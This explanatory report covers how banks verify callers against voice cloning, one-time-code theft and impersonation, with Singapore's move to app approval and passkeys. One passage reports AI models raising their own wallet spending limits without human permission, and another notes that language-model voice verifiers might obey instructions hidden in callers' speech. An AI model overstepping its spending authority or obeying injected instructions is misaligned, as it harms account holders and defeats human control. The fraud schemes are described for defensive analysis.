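Detection got much worse at first when the researchers added noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, a plausible level for a call from a street. Degrading some of the training speech in similar ways recovered most of the loss. Switching from Mandarin to English hurt detection less than one might expect. One of the English sets contained speech that had passed through phone and internet-call connections, so a phone line alone does not seem to ruin detection, although the fakes in that contest came from older and cruder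 generators.

The error rate was much higher on speech from new generators. The test had 326 clips, 157 real and 169 synthetic, so an error rate of about 25% corresponds to about 39 real clips classified as synthetic and 42 synthetic clips classified as real. With so few clips, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 18% to 32%, still far above 0.83%. The eight tools were mostly commercial products or systems that only their makers could run, so a criminal might not have been able to use all of them. But a criminal can pick whichever available tool works best, and the bank does not know in advance which one that will be.

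The researchers found that many of the detector's mistakes involved speech from generators based on diffusion, a technique that builds sound up gradually out of noise. These generators produced natural rhythm and breathing. The older tools in the training set had left narrower clues, such as small breaks in the sound wave, and the detector had come to rely on them. Hong and colleagues argue that new designs appear monthly while retraining takes months or years. They don't measure either interval, but the basic difficulty remains that detectors learn from past fakes.

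Kushnir, Kozodaev and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, point to the same pattern in public competitions, where leading detectors lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar generators. They propose a way to replace a single test score with an upper limit on how often a given tool will fool a given detector. Let *Z* be the probability of genuine speech that the detector assigns to a clone, so the clone gets through when *Z* is above ½. For any positive number *t*,

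share of clones that get through ≤ average of *e*^(*t*(*Z* − ½))

The inequality holds because every clone that gets through adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged, and every other clone adds a positive amount. If the detector gave every clone a *Z* of 0.05, choosing *t* = 10 would make the average about 0.011, so at most 1.1% of clones could get through.

Nobody can average over every clone that a tool could make, so Kushnir and colleagues generate clones in batches, take the highest batch average, raise it by a safety margin, and calculate the chance that the resulting limit is still too low. The limit holds even for a generator that was not used in training the detector. But the tester has to be able to produce speech with that generator, so the method gives a bank no assurance about a tool that criminals have and the bank cannot use.

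An impostor can also attack the detector directly. Kamel and colleagues describe methods that alter synthetic speech slightly until it passes both the speaker verifier and the detector. These attacks work best when the attacker has a copy of the software to practise on, and they often fail when the sound travels through the air from a loudspeaker. An automated caller avoids the loudspeaker by feeding audio straight into the call, though the phone network may still distort the changes.

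Newer verifiers combine speech processing with a language model, which can check both who is speaking and whether they have said the right words. Kamel and colleagues warn that these systems might follow instructions hidden in the caller's speech. Older voiceprint systems did not have this weakness because they did not process what the words meant.

### Most flagged callers will be genuine

Even a good detector can flag far more genuine callers than clones, because nearly all callers are genuine. If a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, 100 of them from cloned voices, a detector that misclassifies 5% of clones and 5% of genuine callers will catch 95 clones and miss five. It will also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine callers, so fewer than one in 50 of the 5,090 flagged calls will be a clone.

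Repeating the calculation with the equal error rates from the Mandarin experiment shows how much the result depends on whether the detector was trained on speech from the tools the criminals use.

| Error rate in each direction | Clones caught, out of 100 | Genuine callers flagged | Flagged calls that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83% (familiar tools) | 99 | 829 | about 1 in 9 |
| 5% (the example) | 95 | 4,995 | about 1 in 54 |
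| 24.84% (unfamiliar tools) | 75 | 24,815 | about 1 in 331 |

A hundred cloned calls a day is probably an overestimate for one bank. UK Finance counted 2,904 successful telephone banking frauds in 2025, or eight a day across all its members, and not all of those would have involved cloned voices. There must also have been unsuccessful attempts, but there is no public count of them. If the bank in the example received ten cloned calls a day, only about one flagged call in 530 would be a clone.

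These sums also help in judging detection companies' claims. A company can truthfully advertise an error rate below 1% if it tests its product on generators the product was trained to detect. Goldstein and Sattar's figure of one flagged banking call in 750 is about 133 in 100,000. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag nearly 40 times as many. So the tools behind that figure either raise very few false alarms or count only calls that also look suspicious for other reasons. A detector set that strictly will miss more clones, and the figure doesn't show how many.

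The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. If agents spent an extra three minutes on each of the 5,090 flagged calls, the bank would need about 250 more hours of staff time a day. Blocking the callers would be worse, since thousands of customers would lose access to their money because of how they sound. If a flag only sends the caller to a second, stronger check that takes a few seconds, the bank can tolerate many false alarms.

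A bank can also run the detector only on calls where fraud is more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 callers ask to pay someone new or change a phone number, and 80 of the 100 clones are among them. With the same 5% error rates, the detector catches 76 clones and flags 96 genuine callers, so 44% of its alarms are correct. It does not check the other 20 clones, but those callers have not yet asked for anything that moves money, and they will eventually have to ask to steal it.

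### When the customer's own assistant calls

All of these calculations treat a synthetic voice as a sign of fraud. That has never been entirely reliable, because some people who have lost their speech to illness talk through a synthetic version of their old voice. It is becoming less reliable as customers let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, deal with their banks.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major American banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources. Her sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them,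 but a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Growth in such calls would undermine even a perfect detector. If 2,000 of the same 100,000 calls came from assistants that customers had sent, a detector that made no mistakes would flag 2,100 synthetic voices. Only 100 of those would belong to impostors, so 95% of its alarms would concern honest customers. Speaker verification would also have problems. An assistant with its own stock voice would fail the check, while one using a clone of the customer's voice might pass but would sound to the bank exactly like an impostor's clone.

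Harder questions would not distinguish a customer's AI assistant from an impostor's software either. An assistant that can read its owner's email and bank statements can answer whatever the agent asks, and so can an impostor's software with enough stolen data. The bank needs to know whether the customer authorised this assistant to do this particular thing, and bank executives told Mills that they often could not tell. Two industry figures said at a banking conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

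On 16 November 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr told a conference on AI in finance that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). The banks could not verify that the agents were authentic, that the customer had consented or that the action matched the customer's instructions. Charles (2026) noted in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* that Barr did not name the banks.

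An agent can meet one of Barr's three conditions and fail another. A genuine assistant may act for someone who never agreed to let it access their savings. Or a customer may tell an assistant to pay the electricity bill, and the assistant may instead pay an impostor who sent a convincing false invoice, the same trick impostors use on customers directly.

Banks already accept powers of attorney, which let a named person act for a customer within stated limits. A customer might register an AI assistant in a similar way and allow it, say, to pay existing recipients up to $200 a month. According to Mills, most banks already permit or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an assistant view an account but not move money, as budgeting software such as Quicken has long done. Read-only access still carries some risk, because call-centre staff use details such as balances and recent payments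 to check callers.

The bank would have to enforce an AI assistant's spending limits itself. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models managed to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission. He gives no details of the test, but a bank would be unwise to rely on an assistant to limit its own spending. Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, and technical controls on what agents can do.

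Consent for a specific action means the customer sees the recipient and the amount and approves that payment. The approval has to reach the bank by a route the assistant does not control. A code sent by text message may not qualify, since an assistant with access to the customer's messages can read and repeat it.

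## One-time codes: Singapore's move away from text messages

A one-time code is a short, single-use number that a bank sends to a customer's phone or that a device the customer has generates. Thieves cannot collect it in advance because it does not exist until the bank asks for it. Banks in Singapore introduced codes in the 2000s to strengthen online security.

### What a correct code proves

The bank's computer picks a random number, stores it with the account and texts it to the phone number on file. The caller reads the number back, and the computer checks whether it matches. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls for at least six digits. The bank must accept the code only once, reject it after ten minutes and limit the number of wrong attempts. Requesting a new code must not reset that count. A stranger guessing a six-digit code has a one in a million chance per attempt.

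Other codes never travel over the phone network. A key fob or an app holds a secret key *K*, and the bank holds a copy. Both combine the key with the current time *T*, usually rounded to a 30-second interval, and keep six digits of the result:

code = last six digits of *f*(*K*, *T*)

The function *f* is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, so a thief who sees one code cannot work out the key or predict the next code.

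A correct code shows that somebody had access to the phone number or device within the last few minutes and that the code then reached the caller, but not that the caller is the person who had access. An impostor can obtain the code by taking control of the number or by getting the customer to pass it on.

### Moving the number to another SIM

A SIM card links a phone number to a handset. Mobile operators move numbers to new cards on request because people lose their phones. In a SIM swap, an impostor persuades or bribes an operator's staff to move the customer's number to a card the impostor holds. The customer's phone loses its signal, and the bank's codes go to the impostor. The bank's check is therefore only as strong as the operator's account recovery. Because that recovery often takes place over the phone, impostors can use cheap cloned voices and automated callers against the operator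 too.

NIST, which restricts the use of phone networks for codes, advises checking for a recent SIM change or a move to another operator before sending a code. A bank that finds that the SIM was swapped the day before can delay the payment or verify the customer another way.

Criminals can also divert messages without touching the customer's SIM. Between September and December 2020, attackers got into the systems of overseas telecoms operators, diverted codes that Singapore's banks had sent, and used them for card payments. *Scams involving SMS OTP diversions* (Giam, 2023) reproduces the government's account. Singapore's operators added safeguards, and police had confirmed no further diversions since January 2021. By 2023 the government was more worried about malware that takes control of a customer's phone, because it can read the code and then delete the text and the bank's payment alert.

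### Getting the customer to read it out

Asking the customer for the code is usually simpler, as the fake fraud departments in the FBI's notice show. The impostor starts a login or payment during the call, so the bank's text arrives when predicted and makes the impostor more believable. Codes from a key fob are just as vulnerable, since the customer can read those out too.

The impostor doesn't need to clone a voice for this call, because customers rarely know what their bank's staff sound like. The caller only has to be fluent and patient. Automation helps most with the calls that fail. As an invented example, suppose 95 of every 100 people hang up within a minute and the other five stay on for ten minutes. At the prices quoted earlier for an automated agent and a phone line, about 9.4 cents a minute, 100 calls cost about $14. With a human caller at 80 cents a minute, they cost $116. If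 each success brings in $2,000, the automated campaign breaks even when one call in about 14,700 succeeds, against one in about 1,700 for the human. The shorter the failed calls, the less a campaign spends on them.

Singapore's authorities consider automated scam calls realistic enough to use for training. In an exercise from March to August 2026, robo-callers phoned volunteers using material modelled on the scripts of scammers who impersonate officials. About 5,000 people had taken part by late August, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

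A call centre that asks customers to read out codes makes an impostor's job easier. The Singaporean bank DBS, in *Making your digibank online login more resistant to phishing scams*, tells customers never to disclose a code to anyone under any circumstances. Many banks include a similar warning in the text message that contains the code. If an agent then asks for the code, the customer learns that the warning has exceptions and that bank staff will explain when one applies, which is what an impostor needs the customer to believe.

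Telling customers to read out a code only on calls they made themselves would not fully protect them, because scammers can trick them into calling a fake number. In September 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) warned of messages about a pending transaction that urged people to ring a fraudulent hotline, where some of the scammers posed as DBS fraud investigators. Asking callers to type the code on their keypad would not solve this, because a fake hotline can record the tones.

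Toh (2026) reports in *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed* that Singapore's Small Claims Tribunal did not regard sharing a code in a scam as gross negligence. The customer still lost his claim for S$3,456 because he had ignored repeated alerts from the bank.

### The OCBC texts of December 2021

Singapore's banks began to abandon one-time codes after a wave of fraud against customers of OCBC, one of the country's three big local banks. Criminals sent texts with a forged sender name, and many phones showed them in the same thread as the bank's real messages. The texts linked to a copy of OCBC's website, where customers typed their login details and codes. The criminals then used these to take over the accounts.

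OCBC (2022) counted 790 victims and S$13.7 million in losses, an average of about S$17,300 each. Victims lost about 80% of the money between 23 and 30 December. In a statement to parliament, carried in Finextra's *MAS to lay down further measures to strengthen response to phishing scams*, the finance minister said the bank had noticed the first signs early in December and should have responded faster. Worried customers overwhelmed its call centre, so some victims could not report the theft promptly. OCBC repaid all the victims, which the minister described as a one-off gesture.

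In January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, and the banks announced several changes. Banks removed links from their texts and emails to customers, set up round-the-clock teams for suspected scams, and made customers wait at least 12 hours for a new *digital token* to become active. A digital token is a credential in the bank's app that ties the account to a particular phone. The delay matters because an impostor who registers their own phone no longer needs the customer's codes.

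### How Singapore retired the codes

Singapore moved away from texted codes one task at a time. By July 2023, banks no longer relied on a texted code alone for risky online banking steps such as adding a recipient.

On 9 July 2024 MAS and the banks announced that, within three months, customers with a digital token would no longer use codes to log in. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (2024), fake websites had made codes easy to steal. At DBS the change took effect on 29 July and covered codes generated by the digital token as well as those sent by text. Customers who log in on a computer now receive a notification on their phone and tap "Approve" in the bank's app. Customers who had not activated a token could keep using codes, though the banks urged them to switch.

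The new method made token registration a more valuable target, since an impostor might use a stolen code to set up the token on their own phone. Two months later, the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Major retail banks to introduce Singpass Face Verification* (2024) announced that higher-risk registrations would also require the customer's face to match national records.

Card payments came next. UOB stopped texting codes to its app users for online card purchases at the end of June 2025, according to its *Safeguard your online card transactions with Digital Token*. The other major banks made the same change for customers with tokens, and added checks when someone adds a card to a mobile wallet such as Apple Pay. By January 2026 MAS and the banks were testing a physical security key for large transfers, according to SUTD's *New physical security token could be introduced this year* (2026),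 a university's summary of a newspaper report.

### The fraud figures since

The Singapore Police Force publishes phishing losses twice a year. The figures below for the second half of 2025 are the annual totals in its *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* minus the first-half figures.

| Period | Phishing cases | Losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 8,552 | S$59.4 million | S$6,900 |
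| January–June 2025 | 3,772 | S$30.0 million | S$8,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 2,492 | S$9.9 million | S$4,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 3,104 | S$9.6 million | S$3,100 |

Ending login codes had no visible effect on total losses. Banks finished the change in autumn 2024, but customers lost money at the same rate in the first half of 2025 as in 2024. Account takeovers may have fallen, but the police do not count them separately from card fraud. Criminals had moved to card payments, for which banks still accepted codes. In most phishing cases in 2025, victims entered their card details on a fake site and then supplied a code or approved the payment with their digital token.

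Losses then fell by two-thirds in the second half of 2025, just after the banks retired codes for card payments. The timing fits, but the banks and the government changed a good deal else in the same months:

- Banks began new real-time fraud surveillance on 16 June 2025, under rules on sharing scam losses, according to Fintech News Singapore (2025).
- From 1 October the police and other agencies restricted the bank accounts and phone lines of people who had helped scammers.
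- From 15 October banks held for 24 hours, or rejected, transfers that would drain more than half of an account containing S$50,000 or more, under the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025).
- By June 2026 about 589,000 customers had used a feature called Money Lock to put nearly S$49 billion beyond the reach of online transfers.

Other kinds of fraud offer a rough comparison. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, losses to all scams fell by 18% and phishing losses by 68%, so something specific to phishing probably helped. But losses to "fake friend" calls, in which a stranger poses as an acquaintance and asks for money, fell by about 73%, and those scams don't depend on codes. The average phishing loss also fell much more sharply than the number of cases. Retiring codes should mainly prevent thefts, while transfer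 limits and holds make the remaining ones smaller, so the pattern suggests that limits and holds caused much of the drop in phishing losses. A few very large thefts in early 2025 could have produced the same pattern.

Phishing continued in the first half of 2026. Criminals collected codes from some victims, then added the victims' cards to mobile wallets or logged in to their accounts from unfamiliar devices. Approving a payment with a digital token leaves no code to read out, but criminals persuaded other victims to tap "Approve" by claiming that the payment was a small fee for redelivering a parcel.

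When major banks phone a customer, their apps now also display a notification as the call begins, so a call supposedly from the bank is suspect if no notification appears. This protects only customers who have the app and remember to check it.

### India keeps codes, the Emirates drop them

India requires two factors for all digital payments, and the second has usually been a texted code. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued new directions on 25 September 2025, which have applied since 1 April 2026. The framework "does not call for discontinuation" of texted codes, according to the central bank's announcement, *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025). Some coverage, including Rediff's *RBI's New Rules* (2026), nonetheless referred to the end of the "OTP era" (OTP stands for one-time password).

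The directions instead encourage alternatives and set conditions. According to *RBI Issues Directions for Authentication Mechanisms*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, at least one factor must be unique to each transaction, except when the card is physically present. Compromising one factor must not weaken the other. A code tied to one payment cannot be used for another, but an impostor can still start a payment and then ask the customer for its code.

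The United Arab Emirates went further than Singapore. Its central bank told all licensed financial institutions to stop using codes sent by text or email by the end of March 2026. The published summaries of the rule mention no exception for customers who lack a banking app. The phase-out began on 25 July 2025. Al Amir's *New rule* (2025) cites SIM swapping and phishing as the reasons. According to Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026), banks said on 22 March, nine days before the deadline, that most customers had already moved to approval in the app. This does not establish that every institution met the deadline.

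### The case for keeping codes

A texted code works on any mobile phone, even one too old to run a banking app. In 2023 Singapore's government rejected calls to let customers opt out of texted codes. It argued that the codes added a useful layer of security alongside other checks, and that removing them entirely would exclude a significant number of online banking customers. When the national login service, Singpass, introduced passkeys in July 2026, it kept texted codes as an option for the same reason.

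Codes also remain effective against criminals who never contact the customer. If a thief buys a million correct bank passwords and can guess three six-digit codes on each account before the bank blocks further attempts, the thief would expect to get into about three accounts. Without codes, the thief could get into all million. Relay and SIM swapping can defeat the code, but the thief then has to deceive somebody for each account, and automated callers lower the cost of doing so but don't eliminate it.

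Banks that keep codes can make them harder to misuse. The text can name the action the code authorises, for example "code to pay $2,000 to a new recipient", so a customer who thinks they are cancelling a fraudulent payment may notice the mismatch. Call centres can accept codes only for low-risk requests, such as hearing a balance, and require a stronger check before changing a phone number.

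## Keys on the customer's phone: passkeys and approval in the bank's app

Anyone who hears a one-time code before it expires can use it. A passkey gives the customer nothing to read out, because the phone sends its response directly to the bank and the response is valid only on the bank's own website or app.

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers that the customer's device generates. The *private key* stays on the device, or in a keychain that synchronises across the customer's devices, and the device uses it to make digital signatures. The bank keeps the *public key*, which it can use to check those signatures but not to make them.

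### What happens during a login

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a draft of the next version of the web's technical standard for passkeys, sets out the steps. To register, the customer logs in by some existing method, the phone creates a key pair for that site, and the bank stores the public key with the account. Later logins go like this:

1. The bank's server sends a *challenge*, a random number that it uses only once. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion different values.
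2. The browser looks for a passkey that the phone created for the address of the page now open.
3. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The phone checks these itself, so the bank never receives them.
4. The phone signs a message made up of the challenge, the site's address and a note that the customer unlocked the key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key on file, and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

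In symbols, the phone calculates

signature = Sign(private key, [challenge, site address, unlock note])

and the server calculates

Verify(public key, [challenge, site address, unlock note], signature) = valid or invalid

If any item in the brackets changes, the check fails. A recording of yesterday's login is useless because today's challenge is different.

A cloned voice does not help an impostor, nor do dates of birth, old addresses or Social Security numbers, because signing with the phone's key uses none of them. A thief who copies the bank's file of public keys gains much less than one who copies a file of passwords, because public keys cannot produce signatures.

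Passkeys also stop criminals from relaying a login through a fake website. In this attack, a customer opens a convincing copy of the bank's login page at a different address. The criminals start a real login at the bank, receive a challenge and pass it to the customer's browser. The browser uses only passkeys that belong to the address it is visiting, so it finds none for the bank, and the attack fails even if the customer doesn't notice that the address is wrong.

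The criminals can still try the bank's other login methods. They can claim on their fake page that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password and a texted code. If the bank accepts those, the relay works as before, and the impostor may also be able to register a passkey on their own phone. A bank therefore gets the full benefit of passkeys only when it stops accepting weaker logins from customers who have them.

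### How many people use them

Most services still offer passkeys alongside older methods. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, used public data and its own deployment figures to estimate in May that five billion were in use. One person can hold many, because each site needs its own.

The alliance's Passkey Index is more informative. According to Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier of digital credentials*, 93% of user accounts at member firms could have a passkey and 36% of those did, or about a third of all accounts at those firms. People who have a passkey may still sign in another way. McConvey (2026), in *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*, reported data from the password manager Dashlane showing that passkey use was rising but remained a secondary option. Shamas,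 the alliance's marketing chief, described the move from rollout to habitual use as "a work in progress".

None of these figures is specific to banks. The closest evidence from banking is that Singapore's phishing losses fell after its large banks replaced many codes with approval in their apps, although new transfer limits probably caused much of the fall.

Approval in an app is also weaker than a passkey. When a customer logs in on a computer and taps "Approve" on a phone, the phone cannot detect whether the computer is showing the bank's page or a copy, so NIST does not count this kind of approval as phishing-resistant.

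### What a phone call takes away

A phone call has no web address, so a passkey signature can cover only the bank's own app. To use the customer's phone during a call, a bank usually sends a prompt to its app. The customer unlocks the phone and approves, and the app may sign the approval with a private key as strong as any passkey. The bank then has good evidence that the real customer approved something, but no evidence that the customer is the person on the line.

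Two criminals can exploit this gap. The first calls the customer, claims to be from the bank's fraud department and says a security check is coming. The second calls the bank as the customer and asks to change the phone number on the account. The bank's agent sends the customer a prompt that reads "Confirm your identity". The first criminal tells the customer to approve it, and the agent then accepts the second criminal as the customer.

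This used to require two people who could keep their stories consistent. Two automated callers can do it by sharing a running transcript. At the earlier estimate of $0.94 for a ten-minute automated call, the two calls cost $1.88, so if a successful attempt gains $2,000, the scheme breaks even when about one attempt in 1,060 succeeds.

Some criminals send so many prompts, without ever talking to the customer, that the customer approves one to make them stop. NIST calls these "authentication fatigue" attacks. Because of them, it no longer accepts prompts that ask the customer to compare two numbers and tap "yes", since people tap without comparing. A number must now pass from one device to the other, for example when the customer types it into the app.

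Requiring the customer to type a number defeats the flood of prompts, because a customer who is not on a call has no number to type. It does little against the two-caller scheme, where the agent reads the number to the impostor, the impostor passes it to the accomplice, and the accomplice reads it to the customer.

### Tying the approval to the call

The most direct remedy is for the customer to call from inside the bank's app. The customer unlocks the app and taps a call button, and the bank links the call to that logged-in session, so the agent sees which account the call came from before anyone speaks. An impostor calling from another phone has no such session and no prompt to relay. The method fails if criminals have remote control of the customer's phone. Impostors can also avoid it by dialling the ordinary number and saying the app is broken, so the bank has to limit what callers on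 that number can do.

For those ordinary calls, the wording of the prompt matters because "Confirm your identity" fits any story the criminal has told. A better prompt would be "You called us at 14:02 and asked to change your phone number to one ending 418," which shows both the request and who called whom. In the two-caller scheme, the customer believes the bank called them, while the bank's records show that the customer called the bank. Some customers will notice the contradiction, but others will accept the criminal's explanation that the system always words it that way.

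Transaction signing applies the same idea to payments. The phone displays the amount and the recipient, and signs them:

signature = Sign(private key, [challenge, amount, recipient's account])

If the phone signs the payment details, a customer's approval of $20 to the electricity company cannot authorise $2,000 to somebody else. An ordinary passkey signature does not include an amount, although a bank can build the payment details into the challenge. The customer must see the same details that the phone signs, so the bank's own app is a better place to display them than a web page that malware may have altered. Signing can also cover other requests, such as adding a new phone number or device.

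Banks can also help customers recognise callers who pretend to be from the bank. Monzo, a British bank that customers use mainly through an app, has a call-status screen that states whether Monzo is on the line, but a customer who gets a suspicious call has to open the app to check. The call notifications that Singapore's banks send arrive automatically, but customers can easily fail to notice when one is missing.

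The remedies cover different attacks, so one does not replace another.

| Remedy | Impostor calls the bank while an accomplice coaches the customer | False call from "the bank" | Criminal changes the amount or recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call started in the app | Prevents it, if ordinary callers have fewer powers | No effect | No effect |
| Prompt describing the call and the request | Works if the customer reads it | Works if the criminal needs a prompt | Works if the prompt includes the details |
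| Signature over amount and recipient | Limits payments to what the customer saw | No effect on the call | Prevents it |
| Call status in the app | Works if the customer checks | Works if the customer checks | No effect |

None of them stops a customer who reads an accurate prompt and approves it because they believe the criminal's reason for the payment.

### What a signed caller number proves

A bank might hope to use the caller's number instead, since American phone companies now have to sign it. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, explains the system, STIR/SHAKEN. The originating company attaches a signed token to vouch for the number, and the company delivering the call checks the signature. A criminal who just types someone else's number into calling software should no longer get a verified mark.

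The token carries one of three grades. The highest means the originating company vouches that it knows its customer and that this customer may use the number. The middle grade means the company knows the customer but not whether they have a right to the number, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. All three grades describe a phone line and do not identify the person speaking.

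Anyone can rent a real number cheaply and make scam calls with valid signatures. After a SIM swap, the impostor's calls come from the customer's true number and can get the highest grade. Many legitimate calls have no usable signature, because the token can get lost when a call crosses older telephone equipment or starts abroad.

A signed phone number that matches the account is better evidence than an unsigned match, so a call centre can reasonably shorten its checks for a low-risk request such as a balance enquiry. If a bank let the signed number replace the checks for adding a new payee, it would again be relying on the phone company's account recovery.

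### When the phone is lost

People often lose, break and replace their phones, and a bank that uses customers' phones to authenticate them has to handle these cases. A customer with a new phone and no passkey looks the same to the bank as an impostor who claims to have a new phone.

Synced passkeys reduce the number of customers who need a reset. Apple, Google and several password managers store encrypted copies of private keys, so a customer who signs in to a new phone gets them back. Suppose 60,000 of a bank's million customers lose or replace a phone each year, and 120 impostors claim to have done so. If they all need a reset, one request in 500 is fraudulent. If syncing restores the passkeys of 80% of the honest customers, 12,000 honest requests remain and about one request in 100 is fraudulent. The bank can then spend five times as long on each request for the same money, and a warning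 sign is more likely to mean fraud.

Someone who takes over a customer's Apple or Google account may be able to restore the synced passkeys on their own device. Providers add checks, such as asking for the passcode of an old device, but the bank does not control these checks. NIST allows keys that can leave a device only at the lower two of its three authentication levels. The highest level requires a key that stays in protected hardware, and a customer who loses that hardware needs a reset.

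In the spring of 2025, criminals broke into several large British retailers by calling IT help desks, posing as employees, and persuading them to reset login credentials. Strong login methods do not prevent this if a help desk will replace the credential for a plausible caller. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to review how help desks check staff before resetting passwords.

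A company help desk can ask an employee's manager to confirm a request, or tell the employee to come to an office. Bank call centres lack these advantages because a bank has millions of customers and has met few of them recently. A bank also has a help desk for its own staff, and a criminal who obtains an agent's login there may be able to reset customers' accounts without calling the bank as a customer.

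It is best to arrange recovery before the customer needs it. A bank can ask the customer to register a second passkey on a tablet or a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or touches a phone. It can also issue printed recovery codes, each of which NIST says the customer may use only once. W3C describes an employer that posts a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so that a thief would have to intercept both. A bank could do the same for a customer who has lost every passkey and recovery code, though the customer would have to wait a few days.

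A bank can also limit the harm when it wrongly approves a reset by alerting every old phone number, email address and device, and holding large payments for a time, much as Singapore's banks delay new digital tokens. The hold inconveniences an honest customer with a new phone for a day, but it gives the real customer time to respond to the alerts before an impostor can make a large payment.

### Customers without a smartphone, or who cannot use one easily

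A customer without a smartphone can use a hardware security key with a computer, but the key does not help on a landline. Some banks issue a cheap card reader. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and types the amount and the recipient's account number. The reader then displays a code that works only for that payment, which the customer can read to an agent. Typing long numbers into a small device is slow, and criminals can talk customers through the steps.

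Couples and families may share a phone. NIST advises organisations not to stop several people from registering the same device, but allows limits to prevent large-scale fraud. Sharing weakens the evidence that the customer approved a payment, since anyone in the household who knows the phone's PIN may be able to approve it.

Customers can unlock a passkey with a PIN instead of a face or fingerprint, which matters to those with worn fingerprints, tremors or facial differences. NIST requires organisations that use biometrics to offer a non-biometric alternative.

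Prompts during a call can also be hard for disabled customers to use. A blind customer's screen reader speaks the prompt aloud while the agent is talking, and a customer with limited movement may need longer than the prompt allows. W3C's sample code allows five minutes, which suits most people, but a bank can choose a shorter time. For a deaf customer, who may have to call through an interpreter, a written chat inside the logged-in app can be easier and safer than the phone line. If none of these methods suits a customer, the bank needs a branch or another trusted route, or it will fall back on the questions that thieves can already answer.

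### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Passkeys and signed caller numbers both depend on digital signatures that nobody can forge without the private key. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

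Passkeys can use any of several signature algorithms. The sample code in the W3C draft accepts three: EdDSA, ES256 and RS256. ES256 relies on P-256, an *elliptic curve*, which is a mathematical structure that makes it easy to calculate a public key from a private one but very hard to do the reverse. P-256 is widely used for passkey logins, according to Petersson (2026) in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*. RS256 uses the older RSA method, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

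Specialists have inferred from official advice that P-256 is affected. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain algorithms, including EdDSA and all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that curves of P-256's size are probably broken or much weaker than believed, and noted that RSA was not on the list. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it does not recommend is not necessarily insecure.

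Two later pieces of evidence support Valsorda's reading. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a working system. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Certificate authorities are the organisations that vouch for websites' identities.

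An attacker who could calculate a customer's private key from their P-256 public key could log in as the customer without contacting anyone. They would first need the public key, which the bank stores and which may also be in backups or logs, as Petersson notes. A leak of such a file is nearly harmless now but would become serious.

The cost of the attack is not public. Petersson cites an outside analyst's speculation that the work might have fallen from about 2^128 operations to somewhere between 2^64 and 2^85. Ten thousand machines, each doing a billion operations a second, would need three weeks for 2^64 and over 120,000 years for 2^85. Renting those machines for three weeks at an assumed dollar an hour each would cost about $5 million. No criminal would spend that to steal a few thousand dollars from an ordinary account. The cost per key would fall if one long calculation could be reused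 against many keys, but whether that is possible is also not public.

Hurst draws a similar inference from Chrome's focus on certificate authorities. A criminal with a stolen authority key could forge a certificate for any website, while a passkey opens only one person's account, so he takes that focus as a sign that the attack is expensive. A stolen authority key could also undermine passkey logins. A passkey signs for whatever site the browser identifies, so a criminal who had a forged certificate and could divert the customer's internet traffic might appear at the bank's real address and relay the login.

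Caller-number signing is more exposed. Hurst found that 16 of the 19 root keys behind the American system use P-256, as does the token on each call. If criminals could forge those signatures, a call with a false number would be marked as verified. Replacing the keys is slow because every phone company's equipment must first handle a second type of signature. Nobody had set a deadline for that, or for passkeys, when he wrote on 4 December.

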